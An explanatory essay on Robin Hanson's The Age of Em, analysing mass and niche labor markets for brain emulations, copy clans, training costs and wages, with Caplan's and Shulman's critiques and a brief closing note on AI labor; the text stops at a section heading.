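# Mass and niche labor markets in Robin Hanson's The Age of Em

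## Brain emulations, copy clans and near-subsistence wages

In *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson forecasts an economy whose workers are software copies of human minds. He distinguishes mass labor markets, where very many near-identical copies do one kind of job, from niche labor markets, where only a few do.

The distinction between mass and niche labor markets comes from Hanson (2016), *The Age of Em*, which discusses it in the section "Mass vs. Niche Teams" at the end of chapter 19, on groups. It builds on two claims that Hanson argues for in the earlier chapters on labor (12) and efficiency (13): almost all workers in an economy of brain emulations earn little more than it costs to run them, and copies of a fairly small number of people do most of the work.

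### Ems and clans

An em, short for brain emulation, is a computer model of one particular human brain. In the book's *Introduction* and first chapter, Hanson describes making one by scanning a brain to record its cells and their connections, then building a model that processes signals in the same way. A good enough model responds much as the original person would, so one could talk with it and persuade it to do useful work.

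Hanson compares brain emulation to moving an old program onto a new computer. In an interview with Andy Fitch, *So Here I Am, a Traveler to the Future*, he explains that a programmer can either study the old program and rewrite it, or write an emulator that makes the new machine behave like the old one and run the program without understanding it. Making an em is like the second option. It requires cheap parallel computers, very detailed scans and a working model of each type of brain cell, but no theory of how intelligence works. Hanson guesses that all three could arrive within roughly a century.

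A new copy of an em starts with the same memories, skills and personality as the em it came from, and the two diverge from then on. Hanson calls all the copies descended from one original human a clan. Clan members trust one another more than relatives do today, so a clan can invest and bargain as a unit. In *Boost For Being Best*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson argues that clans whose members undercut each other on pay would die out, because they could not recover fixed costs such as training and marketing. Wage competition is therefore mainly between clans.

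### What the labor analysis assumes

Hanson first assumes that ems are cheap to copy. Humans take decades to raise, and each one must be trained separately. Hanson told io9 in *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?* that training a single good lawyer would be enough with ems, since that lawyer could then be copied a billion times.

The second is that em minds are opaque. In a talk also titled *The Age of Em*, Hanson lists what an owner can do with one: turn it on or off, copy it, erase it, or run it faster or slower. Nobody knows how to combine one person's musical skill with another's memories. The book allows a limited set of "tweaks", or small useful adjustments, but no redesign. If engineers could build better minds from parts of existing ones, employers would have much less reason to copy whole people, and the clan would no longer be the unit of labor supply. Bayesian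 Investor's review of *The Age of Em* (2016) lists the difficulty of understanding human-level intelligence among the book's most uncertain assumptions.

Hanson also assumes that ems arrive before other forms of AI can do most jobs. A former AI researcher, he based this partly on asking veterans of the field how far their specialties had come in twenty years. They typically said five to ten percent of the way to human ability, which implied another two to four centuries at that pace. AI has since advanced far faster.

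Hanson assumes competitive markets with little regulation, and he analyzes the em economy only after it has settled down. He assumes light regulation because such a world is easier to analyze and because places that restrict em labor would lose ground to places that don't. He concedes to io9 that minimum wage laws could raise pay. But the higher the legal wage, the more employers would gain from running hidden copies, and enforcement might have to be draconian.

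In the talk, Hanson says that preventing low wages everywhere would require global population control, with someone checking what every computer is running. He calls this possible but dangerous. If most ems live in a handful of dense cities, as he expects, only a few governments would have to agree on a limit. But a single holdout could still undo the agreement in an economy that doubles every month or so.

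### Why copying changes wages

Wages today depend on workers being hard to make. Hanson points out in the talk that the world economy has been doubling about every fifteen years while the number of people has not. Most of the growth has come from better machines. When demand for a kind of worker rises faster than the number of such workers can, employers bid against each other and pay goes up.

A simplified example shows how copying affects wages. Suppose employers spend a total of *A* dollars an hour on some kind of work, however many workers do it, and *L* equally good workers share the money. The wage is then *A*/*L*. If the workers are human, *L* is roughly fixed for years, so doubling *A* doubles the wage.

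Now suppose the workers are ems, and that running one more costs *c* dollars an hour. Whenever *A*/*L* is above *c*, somebody can profit by adding a copy. Copies accumulate until *A*/*L* has fallen to *c*, at which point there are *A*/*c* workers. If *A* then doubles, the wage rises only until new copies are running. The market ends up with twice as many workers at the old wage. An economist would say that the supply curve for em labor is nearly flat: a small rise in pay calls forth a very large number of workers. (Hanson's full wage rule also has terms for training and for the difficulty of attracting a rival.)

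The Overcoming Bias post *"Evicting" brain emulations* gives the same stopping rule for an earlier version of Hanson's scenario: copying continues until an additional em's output is worth about what the em costs. The post also distinguishes wages from wealth. An em without capital has only its wage, while one that owns capital can grow richer by investing it, though at no better return than any other investor gets.

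Hanson argues that wages would fall to near subsistence even if most people refused to be copied into poverty, because copies of the productive people who agreed would fill the jobs. He adds that the result doesn't depend much on whether ems are free, since supply and demand set the price of labor whoever collects it. An owner would make little profit from a slave who costs about as much to run as a free worker earns. The argument is strong as long as anyone with hardware and a mind willing to be copied can make copies, but it weakens quickly if a few firms control the scans or the computers.

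Hanson's earlier paper *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* applies this kind of reasoning to computers. In its model, computers at first do only the few jobs where their advantage over people is greatest, which makes human labor more valuable and raises wages. Later, as they take over most jobs, their substitution for human labor can dominate and push wages down along with computer prices.

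### How low wages go

Hanson expects almost all wages to fall to within roughly a factor of four of hardware cost by the time about 1,000 humans have become ems that compete for jobs and about 1,000 useful mind tweaks exist. Hardware cost here means the cost of renting an em's computer and the utilities that support it. Wages fall because these ems and tweaks create competition. A single scanned lawyer could charge a great deal, but not once there were several comparable ones, each of whom could be copied to fill every vacancy.

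An em paid four times its hardware cost spends only a quarter of its income on staying in existence, which leaves more to spare than the word "subsistence" suggests. But rest could use up much of the remainder. Hanson notes that an em who works eight hours and then rests for sixteen needs hardware for all twenty-four, three times as much per working hour as a copy that works eight hours and then ends. He expects most em workers to be short-lived copies, which he calls spurs, because of this saving.

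Over a very wide range of speeds, the hardware to run a mind twice as fast costs about twice as much, so an hour of the em's experience costs about the same at any speed in that range. That cost falls over time as computing gets cheaper, and in the chapter *Variations* of *The Age of Em*, Hanson expects em wages to fall with it. This need not make ems worse off, since their main expense falls at the same rate.

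Hanson calls near-subsistence wages Malthusian, after the idea that population grows until most people can barely support themselves. Pay would be unusually equal, with blue-collar and white-collar jobs paying about the same. Yet the share of world income going to wages would rise because there would be so many workers.

Low-paid ems need not suffer the hunger, sickness or physical pain of historical poverty, because pleasant virtual surroundings cost little compared with running a mind. Hanson also reminds readers that nearly all animals, and nearly all humans until a few hundred years ago, lived near subsistence. The economist Bryan Caplan, writing for Econlib, cites that passage as an example of reassurance that backfires.

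Caplan also objects more broadly in a 2016 Econlib critique, where he grants that brain emulation will work but finds that Hanson's reasoning from that premise "simply isn't very rigorous". Hanson describes his own conclusions as "educated and often weak guesses". Given his assumptions, the direction of the wage argument is standard economics, but the thresholds of 1,000 humans, 1,000 tweaks and a factor of four are much less certain.

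### How many clans do most of the work

Hanson also estimates that most wages go to the 1,000 most productive clans. This is the number of winners after employers have searched among billions of people, whereas the thousand mentioned earlier is the number of scans needed to make the labor market competitive.

Hanson has given different figures. In the talk and in the interview with Fitch, he says that a few hundred human types would supply most of the labor, and slides from one of his talks put most ems in fewer than about 300 clans. Ems earn roughly equal pay, so counting wages and counting ems should give similar answers, and the difference in definition doesn't explain why the figures differ. All these numbers are best read as one rough guess of somewhere in the hundreds, perhaps a thousand.

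Copying magnifies small advantages, which is part of the case for so few copy clans. A brilliant human surgeon can see only so many patients, which leaves plenty of work for other surgeons, but a brilliant em surgeon can be copied as many times as needed. In *Boost For Being Best*, Hanson estimates the advantages at the top by treating ability as 10 billion independent draws from a normal distribution and converting it into productivity using the spread of wages today. By this estimate, the best person in the world at a task would be four to five times as productive as the median person, but only a little over three percent more productive than the runner-up and five percent more than the person in third place.

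The winning clan could take most of the work with an edge of about three percent, but it could not charge much for that edge without losing the work to the next clan. Hanson estimates that this premium, taken as time off, would give about 20 extra minutes of leisure a day. He thinks this is too low, partly because real distributions have thicker tails than the normal curve. An estimate based on the wealth gaps between the world's richest people gives about an hour.

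The other part of the case uses power laws, which describe how quickly groups become rarer as they get bigger. The key quantity is the tail power:

- With a tail power of two, groups ten times as large are a hundred times as rare, so small groups contain most of the members.
- With a tail power of one, they are ten times as rare, and every tenfold band of sizes contains about the same total.
- With a tail power of one half, they are only about three times as rare, so the largest groups contain most of the members.

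In an Overcoming Bias post on the future of inequality, Hanson says that cities and firms today have a tail power near one. Brands within a single product category are more concentrated, which means a lower tail power. He cites market shares for 1,171 brands of food and sporting goods. Of the 48 categories with a statistically significant estimate, 83 percent had a tail power below one. The data exclude brands with less than a one percent share, so they are of little use for studying the smallest competitors. Hanson expects occupations to look like these product categories, with a few clans dominating each.

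The further step to a few hundred clans in the whole economy is shakier. Hanson notes that firms as a whole are less concentrated than brands within a category, and infers that firms do badly when they spread across too many categories. Clans might have the same trouble. If each clan excelled at only a few occupations, an economy with thousands of occupations could need thousands of leading clans. Against this, Hanson suggests that people would prefer to deal with a few hundred types they had come to know well over a lifetime, which would favor familiar clans even in jobs where a stranger might do slightly better. That is plausible, but it can't be tested with the brand data.

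Hanson thinks that probably no clan would hold more than a third of the total, although he expects the share of the top few to rise slowly as employers learn which clans are best at which jobs.

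## What makes a labor market mass or niche

Whether a labor market is mass or niche depends on how many ems do the same job at the same time. A mass market might employ millions of near-identical workers, and a niche market only a few dozen. The difference is one of degree, and a niche can grow into a mass market if demand rises.

In his chapter summaries, Hanson suggests having only one member of each clan in any social setting, because more than one would complicate relations. He also expects teams to combine different thinking styles and sources of information. *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, Reason's review of the book, likewise describes teams that mix several clans. So near-identical workers are mostly in different teams. For example, a thousand teams may each contain one John, one Mary and so on, each in the same role on every team.

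### Copied teams

Hanson expects the members of a team in a mass market to start together and to end or retire together. These teams almost never break up, and their members socialize mostly with one another. Coworkers in a niche market coordinate less about when they start or retire.

Whether ems are copied as a team or added individually depends largely on the number of openings. Suppose a repair crew of fifty does excellent work and customers want a thousand more crews like it. Copying the whole crew keeps the working relationships that made it good. But if a specialist group of fifty needs one more analyst, copying the group would produce forty-nine ems that nobody needs. The new analyst instead comes alone and joins colleagues who started and will leave at different times.

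The type of market affects who an em's friends are. An em normally has to approve a new copy of itself, and can first ask what job, location and friends the copy will have. A mass-market copy mostly keeps the friends the em already has, because they are on its team. A niche copy may have to leave them and make new ones. In the *Introduction*, Hanson says that team members prefer to socialize within the team because this makes its productivity less variable. He also suggests that ems who become lovesick or depressed may go back to a version of themselves from before the trouble began.

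While writing the book, Hanson asked readers of his blog, Overcoming Bias, to imagine such a life in a post titled *Help Me Imagine*. The post describes a close community of fifty to a few hundred people who might clean buildings or repair machines. Nearly all their spouses, friends and tennis partners belong to it too. In the scenario, someone made a hundred exact copies of the community five years ago, including its homes and workplaces. Hanson asks whether its members would want to ignore the other copies or learn from them. They could compare work methods, find out how many copies of their own marriage had lasted, and even eat the same dinners to keep the comparison informative. But if a few copies of a husband ran away, all the copies of his wife might start to worry.

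In The Age of Em, Hanson expects ems to make working relationships similar across copies, so that the copies can learn from one another, while keeping friendships more distinct. But newly copied teams would quickly develop their own cultures, which limits how much one team can learn from another's experience.

The same repetition helps a clan plan. An em can watch older copies in the same job to see what lies ahead, and a clan with many members in that job can collect statistics on how their lives go. On page 241 of the book, which Bryan Caplan quotes at length on Econlib, Hanson says mass-market ems can take comfort in knowing that most disturbing events in their lives were part of the clan's plan. For example, a whole team might end on a schedule that its members accepted before they started. A niche worker has fewer precedents, so the clan can presumably foresee less.

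Hanson gives neighborhoods and parks as examples of shared spaces that are harder to copy along with a team (p. 241). The scenery should be easy enough to reproduce in virtual reality, but the other people are probably harder. The regulars at a park belong to other teams that aren't being copied, and Hanson thinks that intelligent artificial characters would usually cost too much to use as substitutes.

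Very large spaces pose no problem, because all the copies of a team can use the original and rarely run into each other. With a small park, the ems must either move to a "parallel world" version that looks much like the old one, or share the old one and meet similar members of other teams more often. Suppose twenty teams use a park and one of them is copied into a hundred. If every team keeps using the park, it now serves 119 teams, and a hundred of them are made up of copies of the same people.

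### The clan-size argument

*The Age of Em* also connects the size of a market to the size of the clans that serve it, since each clan needs enough members to do its share of the work (p. 241). If a market employs *W* workers and a clan's share is *s*, the clan must have at least *s* × *W* members.

In a market of 10 million workers, for example, a clan needs at least 2 million members to hold a 20 percent share. A clan of 50,000 would have only half of one percent of that market even if every member worked in it. Yet it could fill every position in a niche of 500 with one percent of its members.

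A clan of 50,000 can't fill 2 million jobs with its current members, but copies are cheap, so if it won the business it could make another 1.95 million members and become a large clan. Large clans may be large because they succeeded in mass markets. A large clan can also work in niches, since 2 million members could fill 4,000 niches of 500 workers each.

Hanson describes the link between clan size and market type as a tendency. He writes that the arithmetic "may create a correlation between clan size and mass-market work", and that larger clans "may tend more" to supply mass markets while smaller clans more often serve niches. The clan-size argument is not enough to show that a few clans dominate the mass markets while niches support many varied ems. That stronger claim also requires an explanation of why employers in small markets would keep workers who are not the best available, and this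 depends on training costs.

The stronger claim also conflates variety within one niche with variety across many niches. Suppose five clans each hold 20 percent of a mass market of 10 million workers, while another 10 million workers are spread across 20,000 niches of 500, each filled by a single clan. Each niche has less variety than the mass market, with one clan instead of five. Together, the niches might employ 20,000 different clans, or only the thousand or so that Hanson expects to do most of the work everywhere.

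### Skill, family and lifespan

Mass work can be skilled. The lawyer with a billion copies in Hanson's example would work in a mass market. Hanson compares typical ems to Olympic medalists and heads of state, and he expects automation to leave most jobs at least modestly challenging, in a passage Caplan quotes in his first Econlib critique. A niche job can be fairly simple, such as looking after one unusual old building.

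The number of relatives in an em's clan matters to the em whatever its job. Hanson expects members of large clans to feel secure about who they are, because they can ask for help from perhaps billions of "super-twins", though they might feel like expatriates around other clans. This would be true of an em from a large clan even if only a dozen others did its job.

Short-lived copies, called spurs, can work in either kind of market. A niche expert can split off a spur for an hour to finish a report, while a mass-market team can stay together for a career that feels a century long. Spurs make it easy to overcount a market's workers. If day-long spurs fill the 500 positions in a niche, the work uses 500 new copies every working day, but the market employs only 500 workers at a time.

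A common job is harder to classify when each firm needs it done in its own way. Suppose 100,000 firms each employ 50 payroll clerks, or 5 million clerks in all. A practical test is whether a copy of one firm's clerk could start at another firm with little retraining. If so, the clerks do the same job and the market is a mass market. If each firm's systems take years to learn, an employer will want copies of its own clerks, and each firm is a niche of 50.

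Hanson gives reasons to expect both mass and niche labor markets. He thinks competition will reduce product variety, which should make jobs more standard. But he expects em firms to have more specific job roles and distinctive work styles. In a comment under Caplan's first critique, he points out that workers in many jobs learn useful things over time about customers, tools and suppliers.

Many real jobs would fall in between, requiring long common training and some local learning. A clan that supplied a fifth of all payroll clerks would need a million members whether or not firms' methods differed. But the clerks' colleagues in sales or engineering would vary from firm to firm, so nobody could send the same complete team everywhere. The clerks would belong to a clan of mass-market size, but their lives would be closer to the niche pattern. The number of workers in a job is a good guide to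 their social lives only when the job's surroundings are also similar across firms.

### Caplan's robot-like ems

Caplan doubts that ems would have much of a social life. In his first critique, he noted that Hanson reasons from how humans typically behave, while saying that only a tiny, hand-picked sample of humans will become ems. He asked why employers wouldn't pick the most "robot-like" people, humble workaholics with little personal life who serve without complaint. If they did, and treated the ems as slaves, Caplan thought at least 90 percent of Hanson's details would be wrong. Hanson replied that docility made little difference to most of the book, and challenged Caplan to check five random pages.

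Caplan used a random number generator to pick pages 189, 216, 241, 304 and 336 from the chapters on economics, organization and sociology. On page 241, he objects that robot-like ems would be disturbed by doing a bad job for their human creators, not by "life events". He also sees no reason for them to form clans, since they would belong to their human owners' teams. He finds the passage about parks too obscure to judge. He considers Hanson's conclusion that mass-market and niche-market lives differ from ours in different ways vague but acceptable.

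Caplan scored the five pages 80 percent wrong. Hanson reviewed the same verdicts in *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, a reply on Overcoming Bias, and got 63 percent. He excluded four of Caplan's 23 quotations because they involved misreadings, a quibble over a word, or a passage Caplan could not judge, which left 12 disagreements out of 19. Half of the 12 depended on ems being robot-like, including both objections to page 241. Five pages and one critic can't establish how accurate the book is, but they show that much of the dispute depends on this premise.

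Caplan later explained more fully why he predicts that a large majority of ems would effectively be slaves "with little human personality". Most people would not see ems as human, so the law would not protect them, and humans would decide which brains to copy. Owners could also use copying to learn exactly what their workers could do. An owner could run a few dozen copies under life-or-death incentives, record their output, and then punish any other copy that fell short.

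Hanson assumes that an em keeps the mental habits of the original person. Because em minds are opaque, an owner can't delete the wish for friends and keep everything else. This only partly answers Caplan, since the owners he describes could instead choose people who already care little about friends. The disagreement then depends on whether such people would be the most productive workers.

Hanson says that the most productive people he knows are not remotely robot-like. In *My Caplan Turing Test*, he cites research suggesting that owners treated slaves in complex jobs less harshly for incentive reasons, and that harsher treatment would not have earned them much more. He adds in *Caplan Debate Status* that the first scans would destroy the brain, so the first people scanned must either expect decent treatment or die against their will.

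Caplan replies on Econlib that research on motivation mostly covers workers who are free to quit. He points to Soviet nuclear scientists, who could not leave, feared execution, and built a bomb quickly. Hanson has broader evidence about what makes people productive, but none of it comes from workers an owner can copy at will. Hanson's own ems are also selected to be workaholics who love their jobs, so they partly fit Caplan's description.

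In a comment under Caplan's later post, Peter McCluskey argues that owners could judge ems' abilities so well only if tasks were fairly uniform and stayed that way for a long time. A human owner who checked on ordinary em workers once a day would see them about once every three or four of their years. If McCluskey is right, Caplan's scenario fits mass markets better than niches, because an owner with a million copies in the same job can compare them. With a single specialist, the owner would find it much harder to tell whether a poor result came from laziness or from a hard problem.

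Even if Caplan is right, some jobs would employ millions of ems and others a few dozen, so both kinds of market would exist. The clan-size arithmetic would hold too. All the copies of one person make up a clan by descent, even if they never organize, and an owner who wants them to do a fifth of the work in a market of 10 million still has to run 2 million of them. Firms would probably still copy whole teams as well. Caplan wrote "Agree" under Hanson's claim on page 189 that firms could copy their more productive teams whole and so displace their rivals.

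The parts that depend on ems' feelings would not survive. Robot-like ems would take no comfort in a clan's plan and would hardly care whom they met in the park. Their teams might also break up more often, because an owner could replace one member without upsetting the rest, but a team that had learned to work together would still be worth keeping.

But docility alone would not rule out organized clans. Carl Shulman argues in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* that evolutionary pressures favor groups of related emulations whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group. Such ems would be docile toward their own clan, while Caplan's conclusion requires them to be loyal instead to a human owner who controls nearly everything about them. In *The Future of Slavery*, Hanson treats control of an em's pain, actions and income as separate property rights, so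 an owner might take the income but let the clan organize the teams.

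## How training costs shape wages and variety

Training costs give employers in small markets a reason to keep a worker who is not the best available. While he was writing the book, Hanson gave io9 a wage rule that includes them. Once factories can turn out em computers quickly, he said, the wage for each type of job must fall to hardware cost, plus a share of the training cost, plus whatever it takes to attract a competitor. In symbols:

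*w* = *H* + *T*/*N* + *r*

- *w* is the wage, counted here over an em's whole career.
- *H* is hardware cost over the same career.
- *T* is training cost, which a clan pays once for each kind of job.
- *N* is the number of trained copies that share the training cost.
- *r* is the entry premium, or "whatever extra payoff it takes to get two productive ems to compete" for the job.

When *T* and *r* are both zero, the simpler rule applies, and copying continues until the wage equals the cost of running one more em.

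### A worked example

Suppose that *H* is 100, *T* is 50 and *r* is 0. These numbers are invented, as are the other costs and market sizes below. A clan that trains an em and uses only one copy must earn 150 to break even. With ten copies, each must earn 105. With a million copies, training adds only 0.00005 to each wage, so the wage is almost exactly 100.

In a passage of the book that Caplan quotes on Econlib, Hanson expects wages to compensate for training but hardly at all for being smart, healthy or pretty, because copying makes even the most skilled ems plentiful. He infers that employers would hire more lawyers and fewer janitors than they do today. The wage rule suggests that this depends on market size. If training a lawyer costs 1,000 and training a janitor costs 10, lawyers earn 200 and janitors 101 in markets of ten. In markets of a million, their wages differ by about a thousandth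 of one percent, so extra pay for long training would persist mainly in niche markets.

*N* includes both current and later copies. A niche with ten positions could refill them from the same saved em for five careers in a row, which would spread the training over fifty copies and bring the wage down to 101, as long as the skill stayed useful that long. In *If Uploads Come First*, an early article in which he calls ems "uploads", Hanson (1994) adds that minds might lose the ability to learn after a few hundred or thousand years of experience. Clans might then train only saved copies below a certain age.

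A large market also justifies more expensive training. Hanson mentions in his chapter summaries that ems want trainees to vary a lot in productivity and workers to vary little. A clan can train many candidates and copy only the best one. Training a thousand candidates at 50 each costs 50,000, which is 5,000 per worker in a market of ten but 0.05 per worker in a market of a million. Mass-market workers should therefore be better selected as well as cheaper.

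Employers can also make a market larger by defining the job more broadly. In *Shulman On Superorgs*, a post from October 2011, Hanson expects "some natural efficient scale of training", at which copies of one intensely trained em do a range of tasks. Suppose a clan could train one em for two niches of ten workers each, again for 50. The break-even wage would fall from 105 to 102.5, so training a generalist would be worthwhile if it were less than about 2.4 percent worse at each job than a specialist. Training costs therefore reduce variety in one respect, by encouraging employers to use one kind of worker for several similar jobs.

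### Why a second supplier costs more in a niche

If two equally good clans split the market of ten, each has to train its own em and spread the cost over only five copies, so each worker must earn 110 instead of 105. If they split the market of a million, the second round of training adds only 0.00005 to each wage.

The newcomer also risks a price war. Once both clans have paid for training, either would rather work for 101 than lose the business. If they undercut each other until the wage reaches 100, the newcomer never recovers the 50 it spent on training. It will enter only if it expects enough extra pay to make up for this risk. Hanson didn't explain the size of the entry premium to io9, but fear of a price war is a natural reason for one.

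Employers could reduce the premium by hiring the newcomer before it trains. A newcomer firmly promised all ten jobs would break even at 105, so the incumbent could not charge much more than that. Without such promises, the incumbent might charge considerably more, since employers would have no one else to hire.

### When a better clan displaces an incumbent

The wage rule can also show when employers would replace a trained clan with a better one. This derivation is a reconstruction, not Hanson's own, and it leaves out the entry premium.

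The incumbent has already paid for its training, so it will work for as little as *H* if the alternative is losing the job. The challenger is a fraction *g* more productive but still has to spend *T*. If an incumbent's work is worth *H*, each challenger produces *gH* more, and *N* challengers together produce *NgH* more. Retraining pays when this exceeds *T*, or when

*N* > *T*/(*gH*)

If new workers are 2 percent more productive, each adds 2 to a baseline of 100, so the total gain exceeds the 50 spent on training only when there are more than 25 of them. In a market of a million workers, any advantage above one part in two million is enough.

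Training costs are the strongest reason to expect variety across niches. The first clan to train for a small job can keep it even if a somewhat better clan exists, and different clans may be first in different niches. But training costs also discourage a second clan from entering the same niche, so each niche should have few competitors.

Hanson estimates that the best person at a task leads the second-best by about 3 percent and the third-best by about 5 percent, which gives a rough idea of the extent of this protection. Extending his method to the thousandth-best person gives a gap of about 33 percent.

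| Incumbent's world rank at the job | Best clan's advantage | Largest market the incumbent can keep if *T* = 50 | Largest market the incumbent can keep if *T* = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2nd | 3% | 16 workers | 333 workers |
| 3rd | 5% | 10 workers | 200 workers |
| 1,000th | about 33% | 1 worker | 30 workers |

The best clan would outperform a median worker by a factor of four or five, so a median worker could not keep even a single job if *T* were 50. A training cost of 1,000 is possible, but running one trainee for an entire career costs only 100, so a clan would have to pay for many trainees or very expensive teaching to reach it. With cheaper training, an incumbent is safe only in markets of a few dozen workers or fewer, and only if it is already close to the best in the world.

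Differences in talent could produce variety even without training costs. Hanson notes in *Shulman On Superorgs* that the em with the best average across tasks may be much worse at each task than that task's specialist. How many clans this would support depends on how closely ability at one job predicts ability at another. Talent differences would add little variety if the same few people are best at nearly everything.

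### How much the best clan can keep

A clan that is better than all its rivals can earn more than its costs. In the Overcoming Bias post *Boost For Being Best*, which contains draft text for the paperback edition, Hanson says this premium equals the best clan's productivity lead over the second-best clan. Employers will pay that much extra because they would get that much less from the second-best clan.

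Extreme ability is so rare that even among billions of people, there are gaps between those at the very top. In the model behind Hanson's 3 percent figure, the best of 10 billion people is on average about 6.4 standard deviations above the mean and 0.147 standard deviations above the runner-up. The next two gaps are 0.075 and 0.05.

Hanson estimates 20 extra minutes of leisure a day, which is a little over 3 percent of the ten-hour workday at which he assumes ems are most productive.

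Hanson gives further reasons why the surplus could be larger. Employers will want only people of certain ages, which shrinks the pool and widens the average gap at the top. The top two clans might also agree not to undercut each other and compete only with the third. The top clan could then take 30 extra minutes a day instead of 20, and the second could take 10 instead of none. Hanson settles on a range of two to six minutes per hour of work, between the 20-minute estimate and the one-hour estimate based on wealth gaps. This is in addition to the roughly six minutes of breaks that ems need to be fully productive.

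The workers would not necessarily get this time off. When a commenter asked, Hanson agreed that it isn't obvious how clans would spend a surplus.

In a mass market, the surplus easily covers the cost of training. A 3 percent lead is worth about 3 per worker, or 3 million across a million copies, while training costs 50 in total. Across ten copies, the same lead is worth only 30, which is less than the cost of training. A niche clan therefore also relies on its rival having to pay for training. An equally large rival would need 105 per worker, so a clan that is 3 percent better could charge about 108.

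In a review of the book, Bayesian Investor asks whether em wages would be 50 percent or 1 percent above subsistence, and takes Hanson to be hinting at 50 percent. In the worked example, a specialist with no other copies earns 50 percent more than hardware cost, while the best mass-market workers earn about 3 percent more. Both figures fit Hanson's broader estimate that wages fall to within a factor of four of hardware cost. But mass-market wages near the top of that range would require weak competition, since training costs could not explain them.

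### The undercutting objection

A commenter on the same post argued that copies would undercut one another until no surplus was left. Suppose a niche clan asks 105 for each of its ten workers. Another copy, which will be deleted unless it finds work, offers 104. A third offers 103, and so on down to 100. The clan recovers none of the 50 it spent on training, so nobody will want to pay for training next time.

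The commenter imagined an auction for every free block of computer time, in which ems would bid all their earnings because they would rather barely survive than die. A single copy that escaped its clan's control could make more copies of itself, and all of them would work for the cost of their hardware.

In 1994, Hanson had described a similar process among contract lawyers. But he also compared trained ems to software, which companies sell for much more than the cost of another copy to recover what they spent on development. Some families of copies might centralize the decision to make more, so individual members could no longer copy themselves freely.

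In a reply to a commenter, Hanson says that contracts keep em wages above the cost of hardware. The clan pays for an em's training and marketing and receives a fraction of its wages in return. The em can make a copy to fill a new job only if the copy will pay that fraction too, so the copy cannot agree to work for the cost of its hardware alone. Clans without such contracts fail to cover their fixed costs and go bankrupt.

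The bankruptcy argument explains why surviving clans would have effective contracts, provided that such contracts are possible. If nobody can enforce them, every clan that pays for training loses money, and no successful clans are left to copy. So the reply depends on who enforces the contracts.

In *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson suggests that ems could agree to terms before they are created, including that life will end when they can no longer pay for it. The contract could work even if an em later preferred a low wage to death, because the owner of the computer it needs could decline to run a copy that had broken its agreement. Courts could penalize owners who ran such copies and employers who hired them. This might work well if the law reached almost every computer, but one unregulated data center could run a great many of these copies.

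A clan's charge also works like a private minimum wage, which employers could likewise evade by running hidden copies. In the example, evading the training charge saves an employer 5 percent of the wage in a niche market of ten jobs and almost nothing in a mass market of a million. But a defector in the niche has only ten jobs to compete for, and the clan may know every employer. In the mass market, employers would instead be tempted to avoid the best clan's 3 percent premium, and a hidden copy is much harder to find among a million legitimate ones.

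Theft is harder to deal with than defection because the thief never signed a contract. Hanson warned in 1994 that pirates who stole one copy of an em might make millions more and force them to work as slaves. The pirates would not have paid for training, so they could charge 100 for work that costs the clan 105. Preventing theft requires security and property law. Hanson suggested artificial skulls that destroy the brain if someone breaks in, and thought that ems without strong encryption might avoid traveling as data.

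Hanson told io9 that "open source ems" would let anyone copy them for any task. An employer who used one would pay nothing to a clan, so these ems would tend to lower the premium that clans can charge. The employer would still have to pay to train the em for a specialized job.

### Loyalty as an alternative to contracts

Shulman discusses the same problem in his 2010 paper on emulations and superorganisms. If an improved emulation copied itself as much as it could, wages would quickly fall to subsistence, and whoever paid for the improvement would get little of its value. He offers a different answer, that the copies might be loyal enough not to undercut their group. He also expects an unusually strong incentive for piracy, because emulated labor would be a much larger part of business costs than software is today.

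Shulman calls such a self-sacrificing group a superorganism. To create one, an organizer would test the loyalty of a saved copy through psychological examinations, staged situations and direct observation of its software. New copies made from it would begin with the same motives and agree to be deleted before their experiences could change their values. Such a group could limit its own copying and keep its prices up without going to court.

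Some people might accept this arrangement because they regard a close copy as a continuation of themselves. Shulman cites a survey in which more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned toward the view that a person survives when a machine destroys the body and builds an identical one elsewhere. Others might give up their lives for a cause, as soldiers do. Parents would also have a reason to encourage loyalty, because an em that makes two copies and cares about both will usually want them to care about each other.

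Competition could then spread these attitudes. When wages are close to hardware cost, even a modest gain in productivity lets one lineage outbid others for computers. Shulman estimates that superorganisms might multiply their productivity severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour. They would save an em when it is most alert, run a fresh copy for each task and delete that copy afterwards.

Hanson replies in *Shulman On Superorgs* that property rights, contracts and trade would achieve most of these gains more cheaply. Ems would need property rights anyway to protect themselves from theft and enslavement by other clans, and applying the same rules within a clan would add little expense. He also suspects that making minds more loyal would make them worse in some other way, such as less mentally agile. If every worker is a short-lived copy of one central em, what the workers learn on different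 jobs may be lost, because nobody knows how to merge their minds.

Hanson's point about theft is persuasive, since loyal copies are still worth stealing. A thief could even use Shulman's methods in reverse, testing many copies under pressure and keeping whichever one gave in. But it is unclear from Hanson's argument how well courts could detect defectors, and loyalty would help most where courts could not detect them.

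Loyalty testing, like training, is a fixed cost. A clan with a million copies can afford to test the original exhaustively. In a niche of ten copies, the same testing would add much more to each copy's wage, and the clan would have to repeat it whenever it saved a new version with up-to-date job knowledge. Shulman's solution therefore fits mass markets better.

On Econlib, Caplan predicts that ems would be docile and owned by humans. Such ems would not bargain for themselves, so their owner could set a price as a software company does. This would keep copies from undercutting each other, although the owner would still have to worry about piracy.

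Even unrestrained undercutting would not change the displacement threshold, which is already calculated with incumbents working for hardware cost. But the first round of training would be hard to fund. Employers could pay for it themselves and then hire the copies at 100. In the niche, ten employers with one worker each would have to agree to contribute 5 apiece, whereas a mass-market employer with a thousand workers could pay the full 50 alone, adding only 0.05 percent to its wage bill.

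## What carries over to AI labor

Hanson expected ems to arrive while other kinds of AI were still weak. The book's website puts those other kinds "less than halfway" to human ability at that point, which would leave ems plenty of work. Instead, AI came first, and nobody has yet emulated a human brain. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote more than 90 percent of the company's code contributions in September 2026, according to *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (Montoro, 2026). Anthropic does not define a contribution, so the figure could refer to lines or to whole sets of changes. Claude also led 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from 1 percent in March (*Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, Reuters, 2026), though none of that work was fully autonomous.

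Hanson's reasoning about mass and niche markets depends on workers costing a lot to train and little to copy, not on their being made from brain scans. AI models meet that condition, but they fit some of his other premises much less well.

### Which comes first

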